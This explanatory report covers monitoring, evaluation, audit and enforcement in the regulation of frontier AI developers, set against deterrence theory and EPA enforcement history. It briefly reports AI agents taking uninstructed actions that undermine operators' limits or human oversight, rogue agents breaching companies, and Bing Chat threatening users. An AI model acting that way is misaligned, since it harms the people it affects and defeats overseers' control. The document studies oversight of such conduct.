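# Monitoring and Data Collection in the Oversight of AI Developers

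## What monitoring is and what a regulator of AI developers can see

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about what regulated companies do and what results from it. A food inspectorate monitors dairies when it samples their milk every week, and a central bank monitors commercial banks when it collects figures from them each quarter. In AI oversight, the regulated companies are the frontier developers, the few firms (among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several governments placed new duties on these firms in 2025 and 2026, and most of the information that would show whether a firm is meeting its duties is held by the firm itself.

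A developer knows how much computing power it used to build a model, how the model performed in tests, which unreleased versions its staff already use, and what has gone wrong. A regulator knows only what the developer reports or publishes, and what officials learn by testing products on sale, hearing from employees or reading about accidents in the news.

The gap is widest before release. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and the bill text from the New York State Senate defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish this report for a model that only it uses. Large developers must, by default every three months, send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developer writes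 both the assessment and the summary.

Regulators of older industries also know less than the companies they oversee, but an inspector can sample the river below a chemical plant without asking permission. If an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) does something it should not on the developer's own servers, there is no evidence outside the company for a regulator to collect unless the agent reaches someone else's system.

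### Monitoring, evaluation, audit and enforcement

Monitoring is easily confused with three related activities, and official statements sometimes add to the confusion. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced in December 2026 that companies in a voluntary accord on AI safety had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", although auditing and monitoring are different jobs.

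Suppose a factory's permit lets it release waste water with at most 10 milligrams of a certain chemical per liter. Monitoring here means that a meter in the outflow pipe takes a reading every hour and the factory sends the readings to the regulator. An evaluation tests what a thing can do under chosen conditions. For example, before the factory installed its filter, an engineer ran water with a known dose of the chemical through it and measured what came out. An audit is an independent party's examination of whether a company's systems, practices and claims meet a stated standard. Once a year, an outside firm checks whether the meter is accurate, whether the log matches bottled samples, and whether staff change the filter as often as the permit requires. Enforcement is the use of legal power to correct or punish a breach. If the readings stay at 14 milligrams per liter for a week, the regulator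 orders a repair or imposes a fine.

Each activity depends on information from the others. Without the hourly readings, the regulator would have no breach to act on, except perhaps in a week when fish died. Enforcement also needs the audit, because the readings are not reliable evidence in a dispute unless someone has checked the meter. The auditor needs the log, which covers the whole year, because a visit covers only a day or two. The regulator learned from the engineer's test which chemical gets past the filter, and therefore what to meter. The meter later shows whether the filter works as well in the pipe as it did in the test. Enforcement also provides information for monitoring, since an inspector who finds a hidden bypass pipe learns where the next meter should go.

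In AI, an evaluation is a test in which researchers give a model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and score the results. Monitoring would mean keeping records of what agents do in daily use and counting the cases in which one went beyond its task. An auditor would check that those records are complete and that the company follows its published safety framework (its own protocol for managing catastrophic risk). If a large developer breaks its own framework, New York's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which the law caps at $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Because most of the relevant conduct is internal, such a case can hardly begin until someone brings information out of the company.

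The comparison is imperfect in one respect. A filter changes little between the bench and the pipe, but developers keep changing a model after the test, through further training, new tools and different instructions. An evaluation therefore goes out of date faster than the engineer's report.

### Data on inputs, activities and outcomes

The kind of data a regulator collects also matters. Input data describe what goes into the work. The usual example in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. New York's law sets its threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Compute is useful because a developer can report it before anyone has used the model. But it measures scale, like the tonnage of chemicals a factory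 buys, and two models with the same compute may behave quite differently.

Activity data are counts of what the company or the regulator did, such as tests run, inspections made and documents filed. One example comes from the AI testing center, then called CAISI, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The center had completed more than 40 assessments of models, some of them unreleased, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. That number shows that the center is busy and that developers cooperate with it, but not whether any of the models was dangerous or whether a developer changed anything afterwards.

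Outcome data, such as the number of unauthorized actions per thousand AI agent runs, measure the harm or safety that a rule is meant to affect. Suppose a developer records 20 such actions in 10,000 runs in one quarter and 40 in 40,000 runs in the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 2 per thousand to 1. A regulator that receives only incident reports sees the count double and may conclude that the agents are getting worse. The count still matters because outsiders bear the effects of every incident, however many runs there were. But the regulator also needs the number of runs to judge whether the developer's controls are improving.

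It also needs a fixed definition of what to count. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered a candidate on October 16, 2026, when they published practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker brought about, for instance by planting hostile instructions in a text that the agent reads. If one company follows this definition and another counts every action outside the agent's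 task, nobody can compare their rates.

The agencies created no duty to count anything. They ask developers to share details of control incidents and near-misses with the government voluntarily, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*; the NIST center has changed its name accordingly, to CAISSI.)

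Evaluation results fit awkwardly into this scheme. The number of tests a developer ran is activity data. A test score measures the model's behavior, but in a staged setting, so it is closer to a forecast of outcomes than to a record of them. Regulators will probably rely on these scores anyway, because they are available before release, while outcome data come later, if at all.

### Where the idea came from

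The case for government monitoring of AI predates the current laws by several years. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to track what AI systems can do and what effects they have. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They compared this to tracking inflation, which governments measure routinely because they need it to manage the economy.

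Whittlestone and Clark's main worked example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found large demographic differences. Whittlestone and Clark called both studies audits, though in this report's terms they were evaluations. They wanted this kind of testing to be continuous, so that officials could see which systems were improving and which fell short of known standards.

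They proposed that officials examine commercially available products with no more access than an ordinary customer has, and said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. That limit was reasonable when the worry was a product already on the market. But it leaves out internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, because an ordinary customer cannot test a model that is not for sale.

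Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did not act. Companies would deploy systems that harmed others, and governments would lack the tools to respond. The information gap between government and industry would widen, deployments would surprise policymakers, and hurried, poorly informed lawmaking would follow. Private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited them. The prediction about surprise has some support. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed its testing framework weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. This is weak evidence, because the White House had ordered the framework in early June, and nobody seems to have measured whether the information gap has grown.

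Two years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed closer scrutiny of the companies. The paper had 24 authors, including Whittlestone, from universities, think tanks and developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It said that regulating frontier models would require safety standards, visibility for the regulator, and some way to secure compliance. It described four ways to provide that visibility. Companies could disclose information voluntarily, governments could make reporting compulsory, regulators or outside firms could audit the companies, and the law could protect employees who report dangers.

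The group wrote that "all administrative enforcement measures depend on adequate information." A regulator might therefore need powers to demand documents, investigate on site and require audits, and companies might have to report accidents above a certain severity. This goes well beyond the 2021 view, which was limited to what a customer can see. Part of the reason for going further, which the group also recognized, is that developers often use models internally before wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

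They also warned that sensitive details about frontier models could leak from the regulator to hostile parties, and advised officials to collect only what is clearly necessary and to restrict who sees it. They added that a regulator without enough technical expertise may be captured by the industry it oversees, however much information it receives, and that heavy requirements could slow research, including safety research. New York has since accepted part of the advice on secrecy. Its law limits access to reports on internal use to authorized staff and exempts the reports from public-records requests, which protects the information but gives the public little more access than before.

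### The regimes in force and in preparation

Most of the current examples come from five sets of rules. Three are US state laws, one is European, and one is a voluntary federal arrangement.

| Regime | Jurisdiction | Responsible body | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | California | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; Attorney General enforces | January 1, 2026 |
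| RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | New York | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues for most penalties | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives reports; Attorney General enforces | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
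| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Union | European Commission, through its AI Office | August 2025 |
| Voluntary review framework under Executive Order 14409 | United States (federal) | NSA decides which models count as covered; Treasury and CISA share in the design | Order signed June 2, 2026; framework complete by early August 2026 |

California was the first state to act. Its governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the law took effect at the start of 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act and then rewrote it, and the governor signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislators wrote in their findings that voluntary publication was not enough because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks,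 not all of them gave information that was "consistent and sufficient". The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, has opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect in two steps. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement to file a disclosure statement with the state and the whistleblower protections start on January 1, 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements start a year later.

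Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard. The Paypers stresses that the requirements differ, for example in how fast a developer must report an incident. Both descriptions are fair, but the differences may matter more for monitoring than a compliance lawyer would expect. Reports go to a different body in each state, and unless those bodies share them and count them the same way, no one will have a complete and consistent record for the whole country. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, so a common record is possible but not required.

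A commentator in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* observed that European rules began requiring documentation and cooperation from providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. He contrasted this with the United States, where in his view no federal statute yet supports compulsory review.

The federal framework differs in kind from the other four. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a process through which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The process concerns only advanced hacking ability, and the benchmarks used to decide whether a model is covered are classified. The order states that nothing in the section on this process authorizes mandatory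 licensing or preclearance of new models.

Outsiders cannot say much more than that, because the White House finished the framework in August and did not publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on October 13, said it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it, but nonetheless called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Whether that is right depends on how free developers are in practice to decline, which the text of the order does not settle.

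## Whether oversight is possible without data on outcomes

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information. This statement combines three claims: without data, a regulator cannot detect violations, cannot tell whether its rules work, and cannot learn which rules are needed. Each claim concerns a different kind of data. Advocates of monitoring tend to treat the statement as obvious, but some of the claims are better supported than others.

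### Detecting violations

Whether a regulator needs data to detect a violation depends on what the rule requires. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lets New York's Attorney General seek a penalty from a large frontier developer for four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement (such as certain misleading claims), not reporting a critical safety incident (the law's term for a serious event that developers must report), and not following its own safety framework.

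Anyone can see that a framework is missing from a developer's site, and the state knows when a filing hasn't arrived. But the state can't show that a developer concealed an incident unless it learns that the incident happened. It also needs to know which tests a developer ran to show that the developer skipped one its framework promised, and the facts behind a statement about risk to show that the statement was misleading. The state can therefore detect missing documents without collecting data, but to detect most other violations it needs data, mainly records of conduct rather than measurements of harm.

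Detection matters because a company has little reason to fear a penalty that it never expects to pay. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to get more from the offense than from spending their time and money on something else. Let p be the probability that the state detects and punishes a violation, F the penalty and G the gain from violating. A company that violates the rule ends up with G − pF on average, compared with zero if it complies. For a company that cares only about the average result, a penalty therefore deters only if

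p × F > G.

New York and Illinois both cap the penalty for a repeat violation at $3 million. Suppose a repeat violation saves a developer $600,000, perhaps in staff time and computing by skipping safety tests, and the state imposes the maximum penalty whenever it catches one. The state must then catch 20% of violations for the expected penalty to equal the gain. If it catches 30%, the expected penalty is $900,000, and the developer loses $300,000 on average by violating. If it catches only 10% under the same law and fine, the expected penalty is $300,000, and the developer gains $300,000 on average.

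The cap for a first violation is $1 million, so a developer with a clean record and the same $600,000 at stake would comply only if the chance of detection exceeded 60%. New York's caps were ten times higher before the 2026 amendment, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under those caps, detection rates of 6% and 2% would have been enough.

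*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) recommended that governments compensate for low detection by dividing the penalty by the detection rate. At a detection rate of 10%, the developer in the example would need to face a fine of at least $6 million. The state laws don't allow a fine that large, and once the fine is at its maximum, the state can restore deterrence only by catching more violations.

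These figures probably make the laws look stronger than they are. In Becker's model, p is the chance of conviction, so a state that detects 30% of violations but wins a penalty in only half of those cases has a p of 15%. The penalty also depends on the severity of the violation, as New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) shows, and may be far below the cap. Private citizens cannot sue under either state's act, so p depends largely on how many cases one public office in each state notices and pursues. National Law Review reports that New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, which may raise p there. A company may also lose customers and staff over a violation, and no statute caps those losses, but they too begin only when someone discovers the violation.

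A company that keeps breaking a rule will probably be caught eventually. If the chance of detection is p each time, the chance of at least one detection in n violations is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 65% for ten violations at 10% each. That risk alone doesn't deter the company, because the ten violations bring in $6 million and it expects to pay for only one of them. Deterrence is stronger if the regulator looks harder after catching the first violation, and Stigler thought that enforcement agencies do learn an offender's habits this way.

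If a developer gains more from a violation than the maximum fine, no detection rate is high enough to deter it. Suppose a developer skips a risk assessment to release a model a week early, and the extra week brings $5 million in profit. Even if the state caught every such violation, the developer would pay $3 million and come out $2 million ahead. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year, the lower limit for a "large" one, takes in $3 million in a little over two days. The cap also weakens the incentive to avoid more serious violations, because a developer that already expects the maximum fine would not be fined more for a worse violation. Stigler similarly observed that a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. The caps apply per violation, so a court that counted every missed report separately could reach a large total. If courts don't do this,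 monitoring has to influence such a company by means other than the fine, for example by giving customers or legislators grounds to act.

Becker also discusses the common belief among judges that, as one put it, "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." In his model this is true only of offenders who like risk, since people who care only about the average outcome respond equally to the same percentage change in either. The studies he cites, which covered seven felonies in US states, usually found a larger effect for the probability of conviction, but findings about crimes such as robbery and car theft may not apply to software companies. A safer argument for monitoring AI developers is that the caps on penalties leave detection as the main thing enforcers can still raise.

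### Telling whether a rule works

A regulator can catch many violations and still not know whether it is reducing harm. Stigler's example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which inspected 12,625 plants in fiscal 1966 to check the labels on furs and textiles. It settled 213 cases, or about one for every 59 plants. That rate could mean that nearly all the labels were accurate or that the inspectors missed most of the fraud. Stigler concluded that the agency had no criterion for deciding whether it was doing too much or too little.

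He proposed estimating the damage by multiplying a buyer's loss on each yard of mislabeled cloth by the number of yards sold, then choosing the level of enforcement that minimizes the combined cost of damage and enforcement. Without such an estimate, he wrote, agencies often pursue many easy cases to make their record look better, when they should pursue frequent violators and those who do the most damage.

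Even a good measure of damage doesn't show by itself whether the money spent on preventing it is well spent. The US Secret Service reported that counterfeit money had cost the public about $1.66 million in fiscal 1967, and Stigler guessed that the service spent half of its $17 million budget on preventing counterfeiting. That is about five dollars for each dollar lost, but the loss may have been small because of the spending. To judge its spending, the service needed to know how much the loss would change if it spent a little more or a little less.

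Rare disasters are a harder case, because a regulator can learn very little from a count of zero. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was destroyed in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. If the chance of disaster had been one in ten on every flight, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row. Similarly, a year without an AI catastrophe is consistent with rules that work, rules that do nothing, and good luck.

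For harms of this kind, a regulator has to count more frequent events that precede a disaster, such as near-misses or unauthorized actions by AI agents. Nobody has shown that the risk of catastrophe rises and falls with these events, but counting them at least shows whether a developer's controls are failing more or less often than before. If these events count as outcome data, the claim that a regulator cannot judge its rules without such data seems right, because theory can suggest that a rule will work but can't confirm that it did. This claim is also the best supported of the three.

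### Learning which rules are needed

Governments can learn a good deal about which rules they need without monitoring anyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, argues that evidence includes predictions, simulations and comparisons with earlier technologies as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

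Climate change is an example of how much outsiders can learn without companies' data. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. In public, the companies stressed uncertainty. But independent academics had reached similar projections, so governments could have acted without seeing the companies' files. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased AI model independently in this way.

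A government can also ask companies what they know. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 public comments that individuals and organizations had sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations related to AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from governments, universities and civil society groups contained significantly more research and legal sources. The method counts references, so it would miss a company's description of its own unpublished results, and most of the businesses were probably not frontier developers. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that companies will volunteer what they know when an agency invites comments.

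In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that government officials gather non-public information from developers and build expertise, but hold off on rigid requirements until they see serious risks or wrongdoing. He argues that this suits a field in which many of the worst risks are still speculative, and that officials could learn about new capabilities before a developer announces them. His proposal carries the same risks of industry capture and leaked secrets that Anderljung and colleagues warned of.

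Legislators can write a first set of rules from theory, history and published research, so the claim that a regulator needs data to learn which rules are needed is too strong. They will probably target some of these rules badly, especially those on internal deployment, and will need data from inside the companies to find out which.

### Alternatives that seem to need less monitoring

Several other tools seem to promise oversight with less monitoring. They differ in what information they still need and when it arrives.

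A design standard specifies how to build something. A building inspector can check the fire doors before anyone moves in, without data on later fires. But the people who write the standard must know which designs prevent fires, and they learn that from past fires. An AI standard might require developers to test agents on computers with no internet connection. An official would have to confirm that the computers were isolated and stayed isolated as staff changed the system. Someone would also have to know that this isolation was enough. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods for testing AI models as nascent and ad hoc, which suggests that engineers can't yet say with much confidence which designs are safe.

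Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened, so nobody has to monitor the company beforehand. But a court still has to establish that there was harm, who caused it, and often what the company knew. In the tobacco case, which Bommasani and colleagues recount, this took decades. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link in 1964. The four largest cigarette companies settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories in 1998. Liability did eventually work, in that litigation exposed the companies' deception and they owed an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years, but by the time they settled, the public health crisis had lasted for decades.

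Liability is hardest to apply to rare catastrophic harm. Smoking injured many people in similar ways, so researchers could measure the rate of harm and lawyers could find plaintiffs. Neither is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened. A company also can't pay more than its assets are worth. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets uses a model in a way that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million, so liability would give it reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk justifies. Wills likewise thinks that risks to society as a whole may be difficult to address through traditional liability.

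The threat of lawsuits can lead companies to keep fewer records of danger. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design flaw by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. Liability therefore works better with a duty to keep records than without one. Casper and colleagues argue that the law should require developers to document risks and let outsiders examine the documents. Developers could then no longer protect themselves by writing nothing down, and they would have a reason to deal with the risks, because a court might read their risk assessments.

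Relying on insurance would shift the need for data to insurers. Bommasani and colleagues mention that encouraging insurance might lead the market to give public safety more weight without explicit regulation of the industry. Insurers set prices from past losses. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, so an insurer would have to inspect the developer before offering cover and again at each renewal. The regulator would see the results of this private monitoring only if the insurer shared them. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million also has little financial reason to study larger losses.

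If the law protects them, whistleblowers can reveal information before any harm occurs. But an employee can report only what someone in the company knows. If nobody has measured how often the company's AI agents exceed their instructions, no employee can reveal that the rate has tripled. A regulator also can't plan when it will receive the information, because that depends on when one person decides to speak.

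Published commitments are the easiest source to obtain, because the developer writes them and anyone can read them. National Law Review notes that Illinois, like New York, has made them enforceable. This spares legislators from writing technical rules that they don't yet know how to write. But the text of a commitment doesn't show whether the developer is following it, and a developer may be able to change a commitment it finds inconvenient. Both states allow material changes if the company publishes them with a justification within 30 days. Penalizing broken commitments may also encourage companies to commit to less.

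All of these tools still require information from inside the company. The regulator has to check compliance with design standards and commitments, and courts in liability cases get the facts after the damage is done. Insurers and whistleblowers can supply facts earlier, but only if someone inside or outside the company has collected them.

### The dispute over evidence

If monitoring is a way to learn about risk, it matters whether a government should have proof of harm before it imposes any duties. This dispute became prominent in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Casper and colleagues collect statements from people who wanted stronger evidence. Newsom called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass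 casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed new rules until people understood the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), asking for a high standard of evidence only where policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. This caution is reasonable because measures that a government adopts early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, and developers would still have to spend time and money on them.

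In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

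They also argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could learn little. A government that waits for evidence therefore depends partly on companies to publish embarrassing facts about themselves.

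The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital civil rights advocacy group, made a similar argument in its comments on the draft California report. It wrote that the evidence would develop too slowly without action from policymakers, and it supported "evidence-seeking policy", meaning measures that bring out the information regulators need. The final report by Bommasani and colleagues also recommends policies that generate evidence, such as transparency requirements and a system for reporting harmful events.

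Developers publish some evidence voluntarily, so the strongest form of the claim that evidence won't appear unless rules require it goes too far. In early 2025, before any of the state laws existed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published documents disclosing growing capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves rely on these documents. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites an index in which developers met an average of 37 of 100 transparency indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. It argues more persuasively that voluntary disclosure is hard to compare and easy to withdraw. Companies use different methods to assess the same risk, and some had begun to publish less as competition increased.

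The historical argument also has weaknesses. Casper and colleagues draw on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, all cases in which the warnings were correct. A fair test would also include false alarms and how much the early measures cost. Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that developers have already promised to do many of the things on their list. This is a good defense, but it also means that some of the rules would add less new information than the list suggests.

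The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani was the lead author of the 2024 article and a lead writer of the California report, and four of his co-authors on the article also worked on the report. A demand for proof is a reasonable objection to banning a type of model but a weak objection to a reporting duty, because much of the proof would have to come from the reports.

### Collecting data and not using it

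Data also do not always lead to action. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of internet security. In 1976 an article in *ACM Computing Surveys* documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems more secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5% to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses his program exploited remained. By 2002 commercial providers and a far larger group of users had come to depend on the network, and the chance to secure its foundations had passed. Policymakers had known about the problem for years but responded to each incident separately.

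Agencies can also acknowledge information without changing what they do. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Some of those comments no doubt deserved rejection, and Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. But an agency's receipt of evidence, or even its written response, doesn't show that the evidence had any influence.

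The Center for Democracy & Technology warns of a related problem it calls "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that demand little of them and hold nobody to account. It also warns that badly designed disclosure rules use up political will and regulatory capacity that better proposals need. It advises tying each requirement to a specific regulatory objective. The limit in a factory's permit does this, because everyone knows what a reading above it means. A developer's summary of catastrophic risk is much harder to use this way unless officials have decided beforehand what they would do if it showed a high risk.

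## How enforcement declines and drift goes unseen when monitoring lapses

A regulator can go back to data it ignored, but not to data it never collected. If it stops collecting data, it may be slow to notice the loss, because the first change will be fewer violations in its records.

If a budget cut or a change of priorities leads a regulator to make fewer inspections, its inspectors find fewer violations and its lawyers have fewer cases to bring. The annual figures can then make it look as though companies are behaving better. When the regulator next asks for money, legislators see a small problem and have less reason to pay for inspectors. After some years, the regulator can also lose its baseline, an earlier measurement made by the same method that it could compare with a new one. Even if it gets its budget back, it then can't tell how much companies' conduct changed in the meantime.

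Fairly good evidence supports the early steps, in which less money leads to fewer inspections and then to fewer cases. The later steps, in which low counts reassure legislators and weaken the argument for funding, are mostly inference.

### An example with 1,000 sites

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 factories, and 20% of them violate their permits. It inspects 300 at random and finds about 60 violations. The next year 40% of the factories do, but the regulator can afford only 100 inspections and finds about 40. Recorded violations have fallen by a third even though the true number has doubled.

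The regulator can avoid the mistake by dividing the violations by the number of inspections. The rate was 60 out of 300, or 20%, in the first year and 40 out of 100, or 40%, in the second. Both figures are estimates, because the regulator visited only some of the factories. For a rate r from n random inspections, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

This gives 4.5 percentage points for the first year and 9.6 for the second. The true rate was therefore probably between 15.5% and 24.5% in the first year and between 30.4% and 49.6% in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise. (The formula slightly overstates both margins here, because it takes no account of how large a share of the factories the regulator visited.)

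A regulator can lose two-thirds of its inspections and still see that compliance is getting worse if it looks at the violation rate. But with only 20 inspections and 8 violations, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points, and the regulator couldn't rule out that nothing had changed.

The calculation also depends on random selection. Inspectors usually prefer to visit the factories they suspect, because they catch more violators per visit. Suppose that in the second year they spend all 100 visits on factories with complaints against them and find 60 violations. The record shows no change from the year before. The rate among the inspected factories is 60%, but the rate among the other 900 is largely unknown. A regulator can set aside some visits for random selection to estimate the overall rate, and use the rest on factories it suspects. Random selection also makes visits harder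 for companies to prepare for.

The cut in inspections may even be one reason violations rose. Each factory's chance of a visit fell from 30% to 10%, which would make a violation profitable in the earlier example of a $600,000 gain and a $3 million fine.

### How well the evidence supports the sequence

The best evidence on the early steps comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution laws alongside the states. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found in *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021) that monitoring, enforcement actions and penalties generally declined from fiscal year 2007 through 2018. It identified shrinking resources as a primary cause of the decline in monitoring and concluded cases. Enforcement funding fell by 18% after inflation and staffing by 21%,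 according to ENR's *EPA Watchdog Audits Cite Enforcement Falloff in Recent Years*.

Besides funding, the watchdog pointed to decisions by EPA's leaders as causes of the decline. They chose to concentrate on the most serious cases and, in 2017, to defer more to state enforcement. An audit can't measure precisely how much each cause contributed, but it supports the claim that a regulator with fewer staff inspects less and concludes fewer cases.

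Fewer inspections do not lead to fewer recorded violations as regularly as the factory example suggests. In *Making America Polluted Again*, Sellers, Barrett and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20 years of EPA's public enforcement data, comparing the same period, January 21 to November 30, in each year. They wrote for the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a research network highly critical of the agency's present leadership. Inspections of solid and hazardous waste sites averaged well over 3,000 a year during George W. Bush's second term and under Obama, and fell to 1,315 in 2025. But the number of inspections that found violations stayed between 400 and 600 in most years, dropping below 400 only in 2020, 2024 and 2025.

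Inspections fell by more than half, while inspections that found violations fell much less. Inspectors may have given up the visits least likely to find violations, or violations may have become more common. Nobody can tell from these figures, because inspectors didn't choose the sites at random. It is also unclear from the figures whether the 2025 low in waste inspections that found violations came from leniency, fewer inspections or better compliance, but the network listed it as a 20-year record for leniency in *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* (Sellers, Nost and colleagues, 2026).

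There is no direct evidence that low counts misled EPA's leaders or Congress into thinking compliance had improved, but they would have had trouble checking whether it had. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Performance Measures Do Not Effectively Track Compliance Outcomes* (2005) concluded that the agency's enforcement office lacked compliance rates (the share of regulated sites that obey the rules) and therefore "does not know if compliance is actually going up or down." EPA agreed with the report's recommendations, which included improving its measures. Sixteen years later, the Inspector General's office found that the agency still did not measure or report noncompliance rates.

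The effect on funding is also conjecture. EPA's funding fell first, and its budget seems to depend on many things besides violation counts. The Environmental Integrity Project, which advocates stronger enforcement, reports in *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) that Congress cut the agency's budget by about 4% for fiscal 2026, after President Trump had proposed a 55% cut. The group attributes neither the cut nor the proposal to a belief that polluters were behaving better. Low counts might even help a regulator get funding if it argues that it has too few inspectors to find the violations.

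### US environmental enforcement in 2025

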